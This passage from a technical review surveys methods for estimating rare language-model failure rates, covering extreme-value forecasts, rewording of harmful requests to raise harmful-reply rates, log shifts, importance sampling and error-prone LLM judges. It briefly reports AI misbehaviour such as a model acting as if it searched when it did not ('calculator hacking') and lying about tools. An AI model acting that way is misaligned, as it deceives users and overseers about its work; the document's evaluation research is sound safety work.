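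A language model labels the selected posts, and when violations are rare, its mistakes affect the estimate more than the sampling does. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of posts are violations and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless posts, about half of the flagged posts are harmless. If only one post in a million were a violation, the same model would give a measured rate about 1,000 times too high.

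Researchers have applied similar methods to language models under the name active testing, mostly to reduce the number of labels needed for benchmark questions. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) use a model that takes little compute to run to predict which questions will be most informative, select those more often, and correct for the unequal selection probabilities. On text classification, this typically reduced the error by 25% to 50% compared with random selection.

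*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the approach to longer written answers and found that it did no better than random selection. The paper attributes this to questions that the model guiding selection wrongly rated as uninformative. These were unlikely to be selected, so they received very large weights when they were. An unflagged failure has the same effect in the example above. The paper's own method groups questions by how much a smaller model's ten answers to each one differ in meaning, then samples at random within each group. Its estimate is unbiased for any grouping, and its mean squared error was up to 28% lower than random selection's.

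Both studies used benchmarks where errors are common, so they don't show how much active testing reduces the labeling needed for rare failures. *Active Measurement* (2025) uses each round of human labels to improve the model that guides the sampling, while keeping the estimate unbiased. That could help if the initial filter is poor, as long as some labels come from prompts it classifies as safe. Williams and colleagues suggest measuring tail risks from their logs in future with stratified sampling, in which the evaluator samples riskier groups more heavily and corrects the estimate accordingly.

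### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Under random decoding, a prompt that has never caused a failure still has some failure probability r(x), and this can show how close the log comes to something worse. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast the riskiest prompt in a much larger deployment:

1. They estimate r(x) for each of m evaluation prompts.
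2. They convert each estimate to a score, ψ = −log(−log r(x)), which rises with r(x).
3. They take the ten highest scores and plot the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach each score against the score.
4. They fit a straight line and extend it to a share of 1/n. The score at that point is their forecast for the riskiest of n prompts.

A straight line on this plot means that −log r(x) for the riskiest prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that among 1,000 prompts, the tenth riskiest fails with probability one in a million and the riskiest with probability one in 10,000. Then −log r(x) falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. Two more tenfold increases in the number of prompts bring it to 4.1, so the riskiest of 100,000 prompts should fail about 1.7% of the time.

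The line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approximately follows one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of draws above a score falls linearly with the score when scores are high. Jones and colleagues assume this type applies, by analogy with the scaling laws of language model training.

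For the main test, they had a model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they took r(x) to be the probability of one particular harmful sentence. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. About 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the others missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low.

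The extended line also gives the share of prompts with r(x) above a chosen threshold, such as 0.5, which is closer to a failure rate than the riskiest prompt's r(x) is. Jones and colleagues forecast this share when it was too small to measure with the evaluation set. Their average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with about 3.7 for the simpler method.

These forecasts assume that the evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, that the tail stays straight well beyond the data, and that the evaluation set includes the kinds of prompt that carry the highest risk. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, with r(x) as the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts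 to only 2,050 was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

In Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis, random noise in the top ten scores tends to make the forecast too high, but a rare, risky kind of prompt that is missing from the evaluation set makes it too low. If the scores of common prompts carry little information about the rare ones, no forecasting method can correct the low forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tuned the tested model until its highest scores followed the line more closely, which cut the squared error on the toxic prompts to about a third. A developer can do this, but an outside evaluator has to test the model as it is.

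### Rewording a logged prompt

Most requests appear in a log in only one of their many possible wordings. Angell and colleagues tested how much the wording matters by having the language model Grok-3 rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each (7,725 prompts). They used importance sampling to estimate each prompt's chance of getting a harmful reply. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful reply to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million. For one rewrite, which asked how xenophobic beliefs can be "most potently spread", it was 19%.

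Comparing one original with the worst of 25 rewrites exaggerates the typical effect of rewriting, and the smallest estimates are uncertain. But plain sampling confirmed a large difference. In a test of 100 requests with 100 replies each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst rewrites.

Angell and colleagues then tried to forecast the risk of unseen prompts. They estimated r(x) for a random 30% of the rewrites and computed F(τ), the share with r(x) no higher than a threshold τ. The chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds the threshold is then

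1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if one prompt in 1,000 exceeds τ, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts exceeds it is 63%. The forecasts closely matched the remaining 70% of the rewrites.

This was probably an easy test. If the split was random across individual rewrites, as the description suggests, nearly every request had rewrites in both parts, with an average of seven or eight of its 25 rewrites in the evaluation set. In that case, the test shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings of known requests. Testing it on new requests would require keeping all of a request's rewrites on the same side of the split. The formula also can't forecast prompts riskier than the riskiest one evaluated. Above that prompt's r(x), F is 1 and the forecast is zero, whereas Jones and colleagues' line continues upward.

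### Prompts and people missing from the log

None of these methods can measure failures on a kind of prompt unlike anything in the log, but the evaluator can estimate how common such prompts are. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next prompt is of a new kind is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the log, divided by the number of prompts in the log. If someone sorts a million prompts into kinds and 500 kinds appear once, about one future prompt in 2,000 will be of a new kind. If one in 500 of those prompts caused a failure, they would add one in a million to the failure rate. The estimate depends on how finely the evaluator sorts prompts into kinds.

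Some users are missing from the log. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files. People may well use temporary chats for the requests they least want recorded.

A log of text also leaves out much of the setting in which the model worked. The largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay and the real system. They estimate that the change in prompts since the previous model would have caused an error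 of at most about 2.5-fold in any category. That is reassuring for failures common enough to count, but a rare failure may depend on a small group of users whose numbers change much faster.

The shift can be larger when the log is older. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with five newer OpenAI models. 95% of the predicted rates were within a factor of about 11 of those in recent ChatGPT use. But for six kinds of misbehavior connected with agentic work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. People rarely gave chatbots such tasks when the WildChat conversations were collected.

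An evaluator can correct for a change in the mix of users if the groups are known. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 comes from a group whose prompts cause failures 1% of the time, and no other prompts cause failures. The overall failure rate is one in a million. If the group's share grows to one prompt in 100, the rate rises to one in 10,000, although the model hasn't changed. The evaluator can multiply each group's failure rate by its new share of traffic and add the results, or use a classifier to reweight the old log toward recent prompts.

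Either correction assumes that the failure rate within each group stays the same. *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, a study of estimating rates with classifiers, explains that extrapolating a rate from one dataset to another always requires an assumption of this kind. The assumption is least plausible for attackers, because they may adapt their prompts to the model, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. A jailbreak discovered after the log ended can become common within a day of its publication.

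## Checking and reporting an estimate

A run that misses most of the failure probability can look just like a successful one, so an evaluator can't check an estimate from the run alone. The most direct check is to apply the whole procedure, from tuning to the final estimate, to events with known rates.

### Events with a known rate

Wu and Hilton measured the reference rates by brute force, using 2³² prompts for each. Parulekar and Liu calculate that the relative error in these values is about 5% for a rate of one in 10 million, 15% for one in 100 million, and nearly 50% for the lowest rates in the benchmark. This noise can change which method looks better. When Parulekar and Liu left out target tokens that had appeared fewer than 20 times, their splitting method no longer consistently beat the recombination of activation components, even under a loss that treats overestimates and underestimates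 about equally.

Yang and colleagues get precise references with far less computation for one type of event, in which a particular token v appears somewhere in a response. If v appears at all, there is exactly one position where it appears for the first time. The rate is therefore

μ = E[ Σₗ 1(yₗ = v) · 1(v not in y₍<ₗ₎) ]

where 1(…) is 1 if the statement in parentheses is true and 0 otherwise, and the mean E runs over ordinary responses. Given the text before position ℓ, the next token is v with probability p(v | y₍<ₗ₎), which the model calculates anyway. Replacing the first indicator with this probability doesn't change the mean:

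μ = E[ Σₗ p(v | y₍<ₗ₎) · 1(v not in y₍<ₗ₎) ]

A response that never contains token v now contributes a small positive number instead of zero. If v doesn't appear in a three-token response but had probabilities of 1, 4 and 2 in a billion at the three positions, the response contributes their sum, 7 in a billion. With 1,024,000 ordinary responses of 50 tokens, Yang and colleagues measured a rate of about 4 in a billion with a relative error of 0.74%. Counting occurrences would have required about 4.6 trillion responses for the same precision. The same responses give a reference value for every other token in the vocabulary.

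The shortcut works only when the probability of the event's last step can be read from the model's output. If the event is three tokens in a given order, a response contributes to the estimate only after the first two have appeared. With 512,000 responses, the relative error was still 7% at a rate of about one in a million. The shortcut can't be used when a judge reads the finished response, so Yang and colleagues had to count occurrences of their profanity events. Their relative error was 15% at a rate of about 9 in 100,000.

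An evaluator can still use a rare token in the model under test to check the code, including the decoding settings and the weights. A more common version of the real failure is a better check on the proposal or the score. For example, the evaluator can lower the threshold for harmfulness until one response in 1,000 counts as a failure, then measure that rate to within 10% with 100,000 plain responses. The evaluator should test on different events from those used for tuning. Wu and Hilton tuned their methods on tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, and tested them on rarer ones. However, a method that works on common events may fail on rare ones. Parulekar and Liu found that recombination overestimated most for the rarest tokens.

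The evaluator can also check an importance sampling proposal against failures from other sources, such as user complaints or deliberate attacks by testers. To do this, the evaluator computes the importance weight of each of these failures and compares it with the average weight of the failures that the proposal produced. In the earlier example of two kinds of failure, a single known failure of the second kind would have revealed the gap, because its weight would have been two billion times that average.

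### Repeated runs

The evaluator should also repeat the estimate with new random numbers, and preferably repeat the tuning too. Yang and colleagues trained one proposal per event and drew 500 batches from each. This measures how much estimates from the same proposal vary, but not how much they would change if another training run found different failures.

Agreement between runs is only weak evidence that an estimate is accurate, though disagreement is a clear sign of a problem. In the example of two kinds of failure, a hundred runs would almost certainly all give about a fifth of the true rate and typically differ by only a few percent. Their average squared relative error would be about 0.64, but the expected squared relative error is about 640,000 because one run in a million has a huge weight.

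The jumps don't have to be that rare to escape notice. If 1% of runs gave 100 times the true rate, those runs would account for the estimate's entire expected value, yet 37% of evaluators who made 100 runs would see none. By the 3/n rule, 100 runs without a jump show that jumps occur in fewer than about 3% of runs, but they don't limit how large a jump could be. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data, has the same weakness because it can't produce a weight that isn't in the data.

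Yang and colleagues saw the effect with a token that appears about once in 10 billion responses. The estimates for this token were the most scattered of those they compared and tended to be too low, but they also showed the largest improvement over plain sampling in mean squared relative error.

Checks on random walks can fail for the same reason. Yang and colleagues tested the biased chains on rare tokens using the Gelman–Rubin diagnostic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. They report that chains can pass it without ever reaching the event, because the chains will agree if they all stay among ordinary responses.

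### Choosing an error measure

When the true rate is known, the evaluator has to decide how to score the estimate's error. Common measures score even simple errors very differently. The table shows each measure's score when the true rate μ is one in a million and the estimate μ̂ is ten times too high, ten times too low, or zero.

| Measure | Ten times too high | Ten times too low | Zero estimate |
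|---|---|---|---|
| Relative squared error, (μ̂/μ − 1)² | 81 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Log error, the size of log₁₀(μ̂/μ) | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| Itakura–Saito loss, μ/μ̂ − ln(μ/μ̂) − 1 | 1.40 | 6.70 | infinite |
| Shifted-power loss, α = 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 | about 1,065 |
| Shifted-power loss, α = 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 | about 3 million |

Relative squared error is a poor guide for safety work because it never exceeds 1 for an underestimate, however large the underestimate is. A method that always returns zero therefore scores better than one that always returns 2.1 times the true rate.

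Wu and Hilton chose the Itakura–Saito loss because it depends only on the ratio of the estimated and true rates and because it is a proper scoring rule. Under a proper scoring rule, someone who is unsure of the rate does best by reporting its expected value. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be one in a million or one in 100 million. Reporting the expected value, about 5 in 10 million, minimizes the expected Itakura–Saito loss. Reporting the geometric mean, one in 10 million, minimizes the expected squared log error, but this estimate is about a fifth as high.

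Parulekar and Liu designed the shifted-power loss to stay finite when an estimate is zero. With the weighting they use to compare rare and less rare events, it is

loss = μ^(α−2) · ∫ (t − μ)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = μ to t = μ̂

The constant α sets how heavily the formula penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5 the penalties are nearly equal, and above 1.5 the penalty for underestimates is larger. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss. For audits of catastrophic risks, Parulekar and Liu suggest values of α from 3 to 6. At α = 3, the penalty for a tenfold underestimate is 100 times the penalty for a tenfold overestimate.

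The small positive shift ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, but it also determines how large that loss is. The table uses the shifts from Parulekar and Liu's main comparison. With the same shifts, a zero estimate for an event with a rate of one in a billion would have a loss of only about 30 at α = 1.5 and 3,000 at α = 2. The average loss of a method that often returns zero therefore depends heavily on ε, which is unrelated to the method.

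Yang and colleagues score a method by running it many times and reporting the 95th percentile of the log error, so a score of 1 means that 95% of estimates are within a factor of ten of the true rate. A run that returns zero counts as an infinite error, so the score can still be finite if 4% of runs return zero, but it is infinite if 6% do. The score leaves out the worst 5% of runs, which makes it much more stable than an average of squared errors. In the example of two kinds of failure it would be 0.7, which correctly describes what an evaluator with a single run can expect. It can't show whether the estimator is unbiased, since that may depend on the runs it leaves out.

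### Calibration and the ranking of methods

Before scoring, Wu and Hilton fitted correction curves of the form a·x^c + b, where x is the raw estimate. They chose a, b and c separately for each method and input distribution to minimize the Itakura–Saito loss, and scored each token with a curve fitted to the other tokens. The constant b turns every zero estimate into a suitably sized positive number.

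Fitting the curve requires the true rates of up to 255 other tokens, which an evaluator who needs the method wouldn't have. The correction can also hide large errors. If every estimate were exactly 1,000 times too high, setting a to 1/1,000 would give the method a perfect score. If every estimate were zero, the curve would replace them all with about the average true rate, and the method would do as well as the constant guess.

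An evaluator could instead fit the curve to events common enough to count, but would then have to assume that the curve also holds for much rarer events. That assumption fails for recombination, whose overestimates grow as events get rarer. Parulekar and Liu use the true rates to score the estimates and set the constants of the loss, but not to change the estimates.

The table compares average losses on the one-layer model. The first row comes from Wu and Hilton, and the other two from Parulekar and Liu, who also fixed a small error in the program for recombination.

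| Loss | Token reweighting | Random walk | Recombined components | Splitting over activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itakura–Saito, after correction | 1.37 | 1.55 | 1.70 | not tested |
| Shifted-power, α = 1.5 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| Shifted-power, α = 2 | 84,000 | 312,000 | 7.9 | 670 |

A different method comes first in each row. Without the correction, the zeros put both importance sampling methods at the bottom. Raising α from 1.5 to 2 then reverses the order of the other two. At α = 2, the penalty is about 992 for an estimate 1,000 times too low and about 6 for one 1,000 times too high. A few severe underestimates therefore add more to splitting's penalty than many overestimates add to recombination's. The same reversal occurs on the four-layer model, and recombination is also clearly ahead at α = 2 on the two-layer model.

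A loss that penalizes underestimates can improve when an evaluator inflates the estimates. Suppose half of a method's estimates are exactly right and half are 100 times too low. The average Itakura–Saito loss is 47. Multiplying every estimate by ten reduces it to 4 but adds no information about which events are common. Inflating the estimates may be right for deciding whether to release a model, but it makes them worse for comparing two models. The evaluator should therefore choose the loss before seeing which method scores better under it.

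### When the judge makes mistakes

Everything so far has taken the judge's verdicts as correct. Let s be the share of real failures that the judge flags and f the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. The rate of flagged responses is then

μ_flagged = s·μ + f·(1 − μ)

If the true failure rate is one in a million, and the judge catches every failure but also flags one in 10,000 harmless responses, the flagged rate is about 101 in a million. About 99% of the flagged responses are harmless. Importance sampling and splitting can both estimate the flagged rate without bias, but that rate is about 100 times the failure rate the evaluator wants. Drawing more samples makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

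Both methods can also steer sampling toward the judge's mistakes. If the evaluator tunes a proposal by cross-entropy on flagged responses, about 99% of the expected loss comes from false alarms, so tuning favors harmless text that the judge wrongly flags. Splitting with the judge's score copies partial responses that the judge rates as likely failures, and even after a perfect run, about 99% of the final particles are false alarms.

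A simple spot check can miss the problem because the weights of real failures and false alarms may differ greatly. Suppose a steered model produces 1,000 responses with the following results:

| Response | Number | Weight of each | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, real failure | 290 | 3.45 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Flagged, harmless | 10 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Not flagged | 700 | any | 0 |

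Ten of the 300 flagged responses are false alarms, but they account for 99% of the estimate. They have large weights because they are ordinary text that the original model writes fairly often. If people reread 50 of the 300 at random, they will find about 48 real failures and conclude that the judge is nearly always right.

The evaluator should therefore start with the flagged responses that have the largest weights. Rereading the ten heaviest here reduces the estimate from 101 in a million to 1 in a million. Dobi and colleagues do something similar at Pinterest when the measured rate jumps. They have the model relabel the same posts, and they send the posts that contribute most to the estimate to human experts. If there are too many flagged responses to reread, people can check all the heavy ones and a random sample of the light ones, then scale up the results from that sample.

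Rereading helps less after splitting. The final particles have about equal weights, so 1,000 of them would contain only about ten real failures, and some of those may be copies of each other. Adding a stricter second judge as a further level can help, because it removes most false alarms before people see them.

### Why a formula can't replace the rereading

Solving the equation for μ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

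μ = (μ_flagged − f) / (s − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language-model judges and estimates s and f from human-labeled responses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and illustrates the bias with a judge whose two error rates are 30% and 10%.

The formula works for common failures but is nearly useless for rare ones. In the example, the evaluator has to subtract 100 in a million from 101 in a million. Estimating the remaining 1 in a million to within 10% requires knowing f to within 0.1%, which would take about 10 billion labeled harmless responses. With 10,000 labels, the evaluator would see one mistake by the judge on average, so the corrected rate could easily come out negative.

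*Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the limit instead of the estimate. To test whether the failure rate is below a limit L, it compares the flagged rate with f + (s − f)·L, where s is the fraction of failures the judge flags and f is the fraction of non-failures it flags. If L is one in a million, s is 90% and f is 100 in a million, the adjusted limit is 100.9 in a million. A model that never fails would have a flagged rate of 100 in a million, so the test has to detect a relative difference of less than 1%.

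The judge may make more mistakes on some kinds of text than on others, so error rates measured on a convenient set of examples may not hold for the main sample. Dobi and colleagues therefore estimate the error rates on a subsample drawn in the same way as the main sample. As a rule of thumb, they apply the correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example, f is 99% of the measured rate.

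### Failures that the judge misses

Rereading flagged responses removes false alarms, but it can't recover failures that the judge missed. The corrected estimate therefore approximates s·μ, where s is the share of failures that the judge flags, so it understates the failure rate μ.

A language model used as a judge can miss most defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested one on agents handling transactions over several turns and found that it caught about 18% to 22% of defect patterns. If such a judge flags 10% of conversations, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on how many of its flags are false. In one test the judge flagged nothing. According to the paper, a flagged rate of zero places no bound on the true rate unless people also label some of the data.

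Labeling ordinary responses that the judge passed gives only a weak bound on missed failures. If people read 3,000 of them and find no failure, up to one in 1,000 could still be a missed failure, which is 1,000 times the rate in the example. Reading the proposal's responses that the judge passed is more informative, because failures are much more common among them. If people find another 290 failures with the same small weights among the 700 such responses in the table, the judge has caught only half of the failure probability that the proposal reached.

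Even this check can miss failures if the evaluator tuned the proposal on the judge's flags, because the proposal then favors failures that the judge detects and may rarely produce others. The evaluator can reduce this problem by using a surrogate or score that doesn't depend on the judge, or by tuning with a deliberately broad judge and using a stricter one for the final estimate.

### What to report

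A reader can't interpret a failure rate without knowing how the evaluator obtained it. A report should state at least the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Input distribution | The source of the prompts, with the dates and exclusions of a log, or the version and instructions of a model that wrote them |
| Model and decoding settings | The version, system prompt, tools, temperature, any top-k or top-p cutoff, and the maximum length |
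| Judge | The definition of failure, the judge's version and instructions, its measured error rates, and how many responses people reread |
| Proposal or moves | How the evaluator tuned the proposal and whether it was frozen before the final run; for splitting, the score, the levels, and the type and number of moves |
| Budget | All model calls, including those for tuning and rejected moves, plus the judge's calls and human labels |
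| Runs | How many there were, whether each repeated the tuning, and the estimate from each |
| Zero estimates | How many runs returned zero, and confirmation that they remain in the average |
| Interval | How the evaluator calculated it, and which errors it leaves out |

The individual estimates matter because they show how much the average depends on one run. Suppose that two of ten runs return zero, seven return 0.4 in a million and one returns 5 in a million. The average is 0.78 in a million, and the largest estimate supplies 64% of it. Dropping that run as an outlier would lower the average to 0.31 in a million and bias the result downward. Reporting the median would also bias it downward. The evaluator should instead look at the failures behind the large estimate and, if possible, tune a new proposal that covers them. The evaluator should also fix the number of runs in advance, because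 someone who stops when the results look settled will tend to stop before a large estimate appears.

The usual 95% interval, based on the average and spread of these ten runs, goes from −0.3 to 1.8 in a million. A failure rate can't be negative, so ten estimates this skewed are too few for the formula. The interval also covers only the scatter between runs, not the judge's errors, the difference between the input distribution and real use, or failures that every run missed.

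If all the runs return zero, the evaluator should report that they found no failures, not that the rate is zero, and include the upper bound from any plain sampling they did. With a defensive mixture, this bound needs no extra model calls. If one million draws include 100,000 from the original model and none of those fail, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the rate of failures that the judge catches. This bound is worth reporting even when the weighted estimate is positive and much lower, because it doesn't depend on how well the proposal covers the failures.
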